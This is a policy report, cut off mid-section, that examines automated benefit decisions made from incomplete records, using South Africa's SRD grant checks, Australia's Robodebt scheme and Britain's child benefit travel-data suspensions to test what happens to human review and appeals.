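# Automated decisions about people based on incomplete records, and what happens to human oversight

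## The argument, and a short example that runs through it

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or in effect makes because the official who signs it off rarely changes anything. Welfare agencies use such systems to grant or refuse benefits, lenders to score borrowers, and insurers to approve or refuse treatment. The system works from a record, meaning the data it uses about the person, rather than from the person's actual circumstances. A benefit agency's record may show every deposit into a claimant's bank account, including money from her sister, but not why her sister sent it.

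The worry about where this leads takes the form of an argument. Organisations will hand more decisions about people to AI and other automated systems. These systems have only a partial record of each person. So the people affected, and the officials in charge, will lose the ability to understand, correct or contest the results. Put like that, the argument is hard to test, because it mixes a forecast with several statements about how things work now. It breaks into four claims, each of which can be true or false whatever the others are:

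1. Delegation is growing: organisations leave more decisions about people to computer systems than they used to.
2. The record is partial: it omits or distorts facts that ought to affect the decision.
3. Reviewers do not make up for what the record lacks. A reviewer is the official or professional with the job of checking the system's output, and an override is the reviewer's replacement of that output with a different result.
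4. Affected people cannot understand the result or contest it.

The conclusion follows only if the claims about records, reviewers and contesting are all true of the same system at the same time. An incomplete record does little damage if a reviewer phones to check it, and a careless reviewer does less damage if the person can appeal and win. As agencies delegate more decisions to machines, a fault once confined to one agency becomes a common experience. Clerks with paper files also work from incomplete records, and some researchers hold that machines decide better than people do. A clerk can at least notice that something looks odd and ask about it, though whether clerks actually do so is an empirical question.

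### The canvassing of 2022

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) offers a sample of how specialists describe the worry. It is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the two centres asked technologists, business and policy people, researchers and activists whether AI systems would, by 2035, be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. 540 people responded in some way; 56% chose no and 44% chose yes.

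Those percentages deserve little weight as a forecast. Anderson and Rainie call the exercise nonscientific and the sample nonrandom, so the split describes only the people who answered. Because the question includes the word "easily", someone who expects control to exist but to take effort has to answer no. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the web edition of the study, describes the 44% who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" that the systems will allow control, so that group may include people who were hoping rather than predicting. The question also covers much more than organisations' decisions about people, and respondents wrote about streaming recommendations and driving routes as well.

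The written comments are more useful than the count. Alan Mutter, a consultant and former Silicon Valley chief executive, linked incomplete records to the difficulty of contesting decisions. He wrote that AI equips machines to make judgments "using large and imperfect databases". He could not see how the public would control such systems, since most people will not know who built them, what inputs they use or how the developers trained them.

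J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, answered the same prompt, and his answer works as a reply to Mutter. He wrote that society already delegates important decisions to bureaucracy, digital record-keeping and automated decision rules, and will keep doing so because the world will not get simpler. For him the question is which humans are in control, whether they understand the consequences of the systems they operate and do anything to reduce the harm, and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures.

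Matias's version is the better one to use in the rest of this report. Somebody always chooses the threshold, buys the software and writes the appeal rules. When people speak of "losing human control" over a benefit system, they often mean that control has moved from the claimant and the front-line official to whoever made those choices. That complaint is more specific than a general loss of human control, and it has more specific remedies.

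Other respondents made predictions that can be tested against cases. Heather Roff, of the Brookings Institution, wrote that people get lazy when their job is to stay vigilant over a machine. Researchers call this kind of tendency automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected laws to set high standards for human oversight and systems that fell short to shut down. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought the emphasis would stay on software that supports a human decision where the consequences are critical. When he wrote that, South Africa was already using an automated check to refuse people a subsistence grant.

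### How a record falls short

Records go wrong in several ways that need different repairs. The simplest is a missing entry. A woman gets a tetanus shot on holiday, and her doctor's file at home doesn't show it. Nothing in the file is false, but somebody makes a mistake if they read the gap as proof that she never had one. Another is an outdated entry, which was once true. A man moves out of a shared flat, and the electricity company keeps his name on the account for another year.

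A family that heats its house with electricity uses far more in January than in July. If the company bills the family for a twelfth of its yearly use each month, the total is right by December, but hardly any of the bills match what the family used that month. Averaging like this is harmless until a rule depends on the figure for a particular period, which is how Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong.

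A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. A library counts loans because it has no way to count reading. The count may be accurate (the man did borrow four books) and still mislead anyone who wants to know how much he read. More careful record-keeping doesn't fix a bad proxy, so the agency has to measure something else or ask the person.

The hardest gap to notice is in outcomes, when an organisation learns them for only some people. An employer sees how the applicants it hired turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. It may conclude from its files that it hires well, but the files would look much the same if it had turned away better candidates. Similarly, an agency that investigates only some benefit claims will find fraud only among those.

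Any of these can lead to a wrong flag, where the system marks someone as ineligible, fraudulent or risky when they are not. They can also lead the system to pay someone who does not qualify. People who are paid by mistake have no reason to complain, so appeals reveal only the wrong flags.

### What it takes to contest a decision

To contest a decision is to challenge it, with reasons or evidence, before someone who has the power to change it. An appeal form is not enough for that. The person needs:

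- notice that there is a decision, early enough to act on it;
- an explanation, meaning an account of why the system gave this result for this person (a general description of the system does not count);
- a chance to add evidence, because the fact that would correct the record is often a fact the record does not contain;
- a reviewer with the power to change the result;
- time to get the correction before the harm happens.

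Someone who lacks any one of these may find the others useless. For example, a clear explanation does not help a person who has a document that refutes it but has nowhere to send that document.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without means, and has kept extending it since. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant, which now pays about eight million people R370 (roughly 23 US dollars) a month. Applicants must be aged 18 to 59 and have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as no more than R624 a month.

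The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court over how SASSA establishes this. The High Court judge, Twala (2025), described the procedure in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. People apply online, declare their circumstances and answer screening questions about how they support themselves. SASSA compares their details with government databases, including those of the Home Affairs department, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the revenue service. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month. If the deposits add up to more than R624, the applicant gets nothing. If the bank figure conflicts with the databases, SASSA uses the bank figure. It repeats the checks every month.

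The legal scholar Mark Gaffley of Wits University describes the grant as the country's first large-scale social grant programme to be fully digital, in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). The state told the High Court that it wanted to phase out office applications for all grants over time. That plan concerns how people apply, not how the agency decides, but online applications make decisions much easier to automate.

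Other governments are moving in the same direction. In 2026, New Zealand widened automated benefit decisions by law, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. Selecting a claim for review is a smaller step than refusing it, because an official still has to decide what the claimant should get. These examples show the direction of change, but judging its pace would require counts of automated decisions over several years.

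The case for delegation is serious. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the appeal hearing in August 2026, counsel for SASSA and its parent department said that some 15 million people were on the system and that a process requiring human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis". A rough calculation supports him. If an official spent ten minutes a month on each person, the work would take about 15,600 full-time staff. The National Treasury added that any programme paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, and that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as the bank check. Twala accepted that safeguards are needed and that a grant on this scale carries a large risk of abuse, but he objected to these particular safeguards. Human review would also need fewer staff if officials reviewed only the refusals that people dispute.

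Both sides accepted that the government databases are unreliable because the departments do not update them regularly. People stay on the student aid or unemployment lists after they have stopped studying or claiming. The bank check uses deposits as a proxy for income, but the data do not show what a payment is for. Gaffley points out that a deposit may be a temporary loan or money that the applicant is receiving for someone else. Twala noted that some applicants share an account with relatives and that others have no account at all. The applicants also complained that a single month's total ignores fluctuating incomes, which is the opposite of the problem with averages.

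Part of this dispute is about law more than data. The state reads "income" and "financial support" to include gifts, loans and one-off payments. If that reading is right, total deposits show reasonably well whether someone meets the legal test, and the sister's money rightly counts against the claimant. Twala held more narrowly that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money to which the person has a legal right. On his reading, the bank check measures the wrong thing for anyone with irregular deposits. The state warned that the narrower reading could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost.

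The number of people the checks wrongly refuse is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit that described the unemployment data as one to two years out of date. It suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people who qualified. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by 2026 the two organisations cited a 33% database error rate. These figures come from one side, and Twala made no finding on the rate, but he found that the inaccuracies exclude many people who should receive the grant.

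Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new digital process, but the April regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so many people may have lost approval because of the stricter test rather than a faulty check. A settlement later raised the threshold to R624.

**Reviewers.** Hardly anyone reviews a refusal at the point when it is made. Twala described the bank check as fully automated. He also accepted uncontested evidence that SASSA refused people because their names appeared on a database, without finding out whether the entry was correct or why it was there. The claim that reviewers fail to make up for the record therefore holds in South Africa, but only because the design left them out. The grant provides no evidence of what an attentive official would do with the same file.

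A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. Until Twala's ruling, the regulations barred appellants from submitting any evidence or information that SASSA did not have at the time of the application. Suppose a man loses his job and the unemployment fund still lists him. The application form gives him no way to upload his termination letter, and the appeal rule then excludes the letter because he did not supply it earlier. The tribunal can change the result, but it has to use the same record that led to the refusal.

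The state conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow, and its defence relied on a wider one. The Treasury argued that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions and that the government could amend the rule to allow new information. Twala declared the ban on new evidence invalid, but he did not think a wider appeal would be enough by itself, because the delay between application and appeal would still leave applicants without the grant, which people use to buy food.

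Roberts reports another figure from the two organisations, a 99% rejection rate on appeal. The rate could be this high because appellants cannot add anything, or because nearly all the original refusals were correct. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent check on a sample of refusals.

The bank rule for the South African grant fits in one sentence, so a claimant could understand exactly why deposits of R700 disqualified her. The main obstacle was that she could not do anything about it. People often confuse understanding a decision with being able to contest it, and the grant is a clear example of a decision that claimants could understand but not contest.

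The case also offers weaker support than expected for the idea that officials lose control of the system. According to Twala, SASSA's own reports described the bank check as a blunt instrument. The officials knew what it did, and Twala concluded that they kept it to cut costs by reducing the number of beneficiaries, pointing out that the government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million. The Treasury denies this and says the checks exist to exclude people who are not entitled to the grant. On either account, the answer to Matias's question about which humans are in control is the people in the ministries.

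In January 2025 Twala struck down the database checks, the bank check, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence on appeal. The government sought leave to appeal, which Twala granted because of the case's "complexity and seriousness", allAfrica reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the matter on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. At the hearing, counsel for SASSA acknowledged that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. They can do that only if they are allowed to submit new evidence, which the regulation before the High Court forbade.

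The appeal court had still not ruled when the Department of Social Development briefed Parliament in late 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The department was holding back its plan for a permanent income support policy until the judgment came, and the government had extended the existing grant to March 2028. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) explains that the government is contesting the High Court's orders and has not changed the system in response to them. So far, the court win has not brought timely help to the person without the R370.

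### Three kinds of system

Gaffley's title mentions AI, but the checks Twala described are rule-based. A rule-based system is software that applies rules written by people, such as "refuse if deposits exceed R624". Nothing in his account suggests software that learns from data. Developers of a machine-learning model fit its scoring formula to past cases, such as thousands of old claims that investigators marked as correct or incorrect, rather than writing it by hand. A language model, such as those behind chat assistants, is a machine-learning model that reads and writes text. All three can produce automated decisions, and people often call all three AI in public debate.

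Gaffley argues that the risks in the South African case could turn up in many uses of AI, which is right for some of them. An outdated entry on the unemployment list can cause a wrong result whether the system is a fixed rule, a fitted score or a language model reading a printout of the list. A ban on new evidence blocks the appellant whatever software produced the refusal. Because these faults lie outside the software, evidence about records and appeal procedures applies fairly well across different kinds of system.

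If the database checks wrongly exclude a third of eligible people, we cannot infer from that how often a machine-learning model would do so. The model might do better, for instance by learning that a single large deposit seldom means steady income. But it could learn this only from past cases where someone established the truth, and an agency that never rechecks the people it refused has few such cases. These missing outcomes matter much more for a machine-learning model than for a written rule.

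Decisions also get harder to explain when they depend on a score that combines a hundred inputs. Anyone can read the R624 rule, and a court can strike it out, but even an official who wants to explain a refusal based on such a score may not be able to. The South African grant therefore probably understates how hard it can be to understand a result. Language models can process a letter or a doctor's note that a database has no field for, which would make the record less partial if the procedure allows such documents. They can also omit or misstate things in a summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary has no easy way to tell.

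## Australia's Robodebt scheme: yearly income treated as fortnightly income

Australia pays working-age benefits fortnightly, and under the Social Security Act 1991 the amount depends on what the claimant actually earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services took yearly pay figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and told hundreds of thousands of current and former claimants to pay money back.

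In the Federal Court case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. That is an average of roughly A$4,070 per person. The government collected about A$751 million of it, from about 381,000 people.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could take only specific, predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme therefore offers little evidence about machine learning, but it can be compared with the similar checks that human officers in the same department had made for years before it.

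### From data match to debt notice

The law blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduced the Commission's overview of the process, which went like this:

1. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period. They could give the whole financial year as the period, even if the person had worked for only part of it.
2. The department's software compared that total with the income the person had declared.
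3. If the two disagreed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It recalculated the benefit from those averages, and the department claimed the difference as a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

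The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. Some people had their income averaged because they logged on and honestly confirmed the employer's figure, which was the right total for the year. Nobody warned them that the department would average it if they did.

In a simplified example of the error, a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She correctly reports zero income for each fortnight on benefits, and her employer correctly reports paying her A$20,800 for the year. Benefits in this example fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

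| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$800 | A$800 |
| Correct cut in benefit | none (no benefit paid) | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | none (no benefit paid) | A$325 |

A$800 is A$650 over the threshold, and half of that is the A$325. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates a debt of A$4,225 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$4,647.50.

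If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the money over only those 13 fortnights, and there would have been no debt. Exact dates help less when pay varies within a job. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone on benefits who earns A$300 one fortnight and nothing the next averages A$150 a fortnight, so the system finds no overpayment, although under the same rule her benefit should have fallen by A$75 in the first fortnight.

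The department knew that the method was unreliable. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A difference could be small or in the person's favour, so the figure does not show how many people owed nothing. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Commission, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it most exposed people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

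### The checks that the department removed

Before Robodebt, the department used the same kind of data match to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers seldom averaged yearly income across fortnights, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and some other evidence that the pay had been steady.

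To save money, Robodebt skipped all of this unless the person provided better information. In its 2015 budget package, the government promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, most of them from this measure, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

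Officers previously had to establish that a debt existed, but under Robodebt recipients had to do the work of disproving it, for pay going back as much as five years. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Old payslips could be hard to get because some employers had closed and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. British parents later faced a similar demand when the government stopped their child benefit on the basis of incomplete travel records.

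Many people never looked for payslips. Letters went to the addresses on file, which for former claimants could be years old. The Attorney-General's Department notes that about 60% of recipients in the 2015 pilot did not respond, far more than officials had assumed when they costed the scheme. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of their department, but a manager stopped it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts from averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

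When the department received no reply, the software filled the gap with an average, and the department treated the result as proof. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people who wanted to dispute a debt had little to go on. The rule was about as simple as the South African bank check, but people in Australia could not see it.

Putting a person back into the process did not fix it. In early 2017, after weeks of bad press, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before any calculation by averaging. Averaging stayed, and the scheme ran until November 2019. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not find the information needed to investigate a discrepancy, and she wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. She had no power to change the rule herself, and the Commission found that the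 head of the department failed to engage with her concerns.

### The government's case for the scheme

Some people do receive more than they are entitled to, and the government has good reason to recover the money. The data match had found 866,857 possible overpayments for three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. The department maintained that it averaged income only as a last resort, on the best evidence available, after people had had a chance to correct the figures. The 2026 settlement includes a category for people who did owe money, whose debts, recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as what the government had collected.

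I don't think much of this survives a look at the numbers.

A discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, as the example of the woman shows. Officers had already worked through the 20,000 or so files most likely to show overpayments for each of those years, and the Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The last resort was used for 76% of people.

The department often cited the fact that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, which critics turned into a "20 per cent error rate". Neither figure measures accuracy, because someone who never opened the letter could be given a debt calculated by averaging and would then count towards the 80%.

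The scheme also failed to deliver the promised savings. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many contract and labour-hire staff to deal with enquiries. The department could have kept the data match and let officers decide which discrepancies were debts, but it would have had to promise much smaller savings in the budget.

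No one knows how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing. The debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove them, but some may have been owed.

### The law

Even when the tax office's yearly total was correct, a debt calculated by averaging it could be unlawful, because the Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that debts from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A brief to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

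Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had signed the February brief. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him such averaging was an established practice.

Parliament could in principle have legalised averaging. The woman in the example would then have legally owed A$4,225 for months when she earned nothing. A legal check would have stopped Robodebt in 2015, but it would not stop a bad rule that Parliament had approved.

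### Why winning an appeal changed nothing for anyone else

People could challenge a debt in the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Some won because an average alone does not prove what a person earned in a given fortnight. That reasoning applied to everyone in their position, but the department followed the tribunal's directions only in each individual case, such as by obtaining other evidence of income, and kept using averages for everyone else.

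The law required the government to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the department could appeal to the second tier if it disagreed with one. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal did not publish first-tier social security decisions, and that an appeal would have made them public. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the rule in use and the rulings out of public view, so other recipients could not find them to cite in their own cases.

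One decision on 8 March 2017 expressly held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the calculation. The department did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read the decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department's chief counsel had a summary of it by May 2017.

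The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, might have challenged the whole scheme in a way that single appeals could not. His office examined it in early 2017 and asked for the legal advice. Social Services first withheld the 2014 warning, then handed it over with an explanation that the Commission called dishonest. The Ombudsman's April report raised many technical problems but did not address whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that it was.

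The tribunal rulings had some effect once their reasoning became public. Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided some of these cases as a tribunal member, published a critique in April 2018. Another member relied on the critique in a ruling, which led Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft in August 2018 said that this kind of averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

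Two people then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice, and was told in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that the averaged figures could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after the March 2017 ruling, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based only on averaged income.

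### Refunds, deaths and two settlements

A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the main claim for repayment, and the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It settled the class action that November, and the court approved about A$112 million in compensation in June 2021.

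The harm went beyond money. In its 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some people first heard of their debt from a collector, and some paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt. A number of people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Commission found that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two whose families had named the scheme as a factor, and that he did not order a comprehensive review. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

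The inquiry also made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Based on these, two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or did not care whether it was, and went ahead regardless of the harm. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, but no court has tried it.

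People who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had repaid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the claim caused them a loss. People can instead choose an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments are due in mid-2028.

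The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, far fewer than the 433,000 with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the debts and both settlements, so it seems to include roughly A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected.

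### The Commission's recommendations on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them directly about automation. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of each system on the department's website, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems.

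Publishing the business rules would probably have helped most in 2015, because anyone who knew the Act could have seen that averaging conflicted with it. The website explanation would have helped less, because it would not have told a woman billed A$4,225 how the department calculated that amount.

To address the ignored rulings, the Commission also recommended that the agency set up a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that raise such issues. It further recommended that staff stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless legislation expressly allows them to continue.

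The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists 56 recommendations and says the government accepted all of them, at least in principle. The Commission had asked the government only to consider the legal framework and the audit body, so accepting those recommendations committed it to very little. The government later introduced an aged care assessment tool whose results the assessors cannot change.

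## Britain's child benefit checks: travel records with missing return journeys

Britain's child benefit checks of 2025 applied a reasonable rule to incomplete travel records, whereas Robodebt applied a bad rule to yearly totals that were often correct. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. With some exceptions, the claimant must live in the UK. A family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without reporting it may keep receiving the benefit for years.

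HMRC tried to find these parents with airline data. Between August and October 2025 it stopped the payments of 23,794 claimants, and most of them turned out to be eligible. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

### From a flight record to a stopped payment

HMRC gave the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, each claimant's name, National Insurance number, date of birth and address. The Home Office compared these with passenger data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Eight weeks away is normally enough to end entitlement (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*), so the 12-week threshold left some margin.

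HMRC staff then took a few groups off the list, such as claimants who had died and crown servants working abroad. They suspended everyone else's payments and wrote to ask for proof of UK residence within a month. If the proof satisfied them, they restored and backdated the payments. Claimants who did not reply lost the benefit, though they could still ask for an internal review or appeal.

The checks matched data under a fixed condition and did not use machine learning. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because staff suspended each payment by hand and read any evidence before deciding eligibility. That is a fair description of the final decisions, but it is less convincing for the suspensions, because all 23,794 enquiries began with a suspension, when staff had little to go on except the match.

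The passenger data come mainly from details that airlines and other operators collect before a journey, so they include people who booked a trip and then missed the flight or cancelled because a child was ill. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of people arriving. The Home Office therefore needed a passenger record for the return journey to know that someone had come home, and in 2025 it matched only flights.

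Suppose a woman in Belfast flies to Spain from her local airport, flies back to Dublin and drives home across the land border. The matched data includes her departure but not her return. The same gap appears for a family that flies to France and takes the ferry back. Some travel records were also wrong or belonged to somebody else.

The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not prove where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

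### What HMRC changed after the pilot

HMRC first tried the match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024, and investigated 4,183 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance officers looked each person up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax from wages and report it. If the person had worked for a UK employer during or after the supposed absence, the officer let the payment continue. Officers cleared 527 people this way.

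The check took some judgement, because an occupational pension can look like a wage, a company director may live anywhere, and an international employer may be paying someone who works abroad.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people and found 2,245 (61%) ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. It took this as support for suspending payments at the start. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent. The pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

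For the rollout, staff at a workshop in May 2025 moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced officers from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and judged the check too complicated for them to do at the start. HMRC does not seem to have been short of staff, since Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the expansion came with 180 additional counter-fraud staff.

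John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs a different reason in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that the change was meant to streamline the process. Both reasons could be true, but the staffing one is more informative. When the trouble started, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified check, which they were using by the end of October. HMRC could presumably have done the same in August.

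Two other things changed. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) got a much longer form. The Home Office data covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed how the changes might affect eligible families. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not hear about the changes. HMRC's performance figures counted ineligible claims and money saved, so wrongly stopped payments did not show up as failures. The first clear warning came from phone calls. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total.

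### How many of the claimants were eligible

Officials gave Parliament very different numbers over the following months. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that by the end of December HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the claimants (71%) as eligible and found 1,109 (just under 5%) non-compliant. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, took this to mean about 5% of the claims were fraudulent and said it was a lot of pain to have gone through. Marks answered that the figure would probably settle between 30% and 50%, because about 5,600 cases were still open.

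He was right about that, but his figures were wrong. HMRC had included cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks (2026) sent the corrected monthly series to the Treasury Committee in a letter on 2 September.

| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
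| End of December 2025, as reported in January | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The correction explains most of the fall in the eligible count. Ineligible claims jumped because HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February and ruled some 8,600 of them ineligible. Marks had told the committee that in the open cases the customer had not responded to letters or calls and "is deemed to have left the country". So HMRC counted people who never replied as open cases until the new year, and then counted most of them as ineligible.

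The published totals do not separate claimants whom HMRC showed to be living abroad from those who did not reply. Not replying is fairly good evidence that a claimant has emigrated, since a parent in Leeds whose payments stop has a strong reason to ring up, while one who left three years ago may not see the letter. But a parent who is ill or has moved house may also fail to reply. The ineligible total fell by about 300 between March and July as a result of internal reviews, which covered only people who asked for one. Checking a sample of the claimants who did not reply would give an estimate of how many others were eligible.

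Using figures from April 2026, the National Audit Office counted 9,010 of the 23,794 matches (38%) as ineligible and 14,156 (59%) as eligible. Most of the rest were cases HMRC had reopened after a request for review. The press release for the investigation, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning. That figure appears to refer to the 8,829 people HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. It leaves out another 5,327 who also lost their payments without warning, and whose payments HMRC restored after the late PAYE check.

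Measured on the same basis, 54% of matches in the pilot were ineligible. The missing PAYE check does not explain the drop to 38%, because the comparison includes the people whom that check cleared in both periods. HMRC says the rate fell because, from the autumn, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The watchdog agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the people now counted as eligible are not. The longer period of travel data may also have contributed, since it gave each traveller more chances to have a return journey missing. However, HMRC says the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

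The 38% could therefore be too high, if many claimants who did not respond were eligible, or too low, if many people who confirmed by telephone were not.

### Why an accurate match can produce mostly wrong flags

A match can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Whether that happens depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of all claimants who are ineligible;
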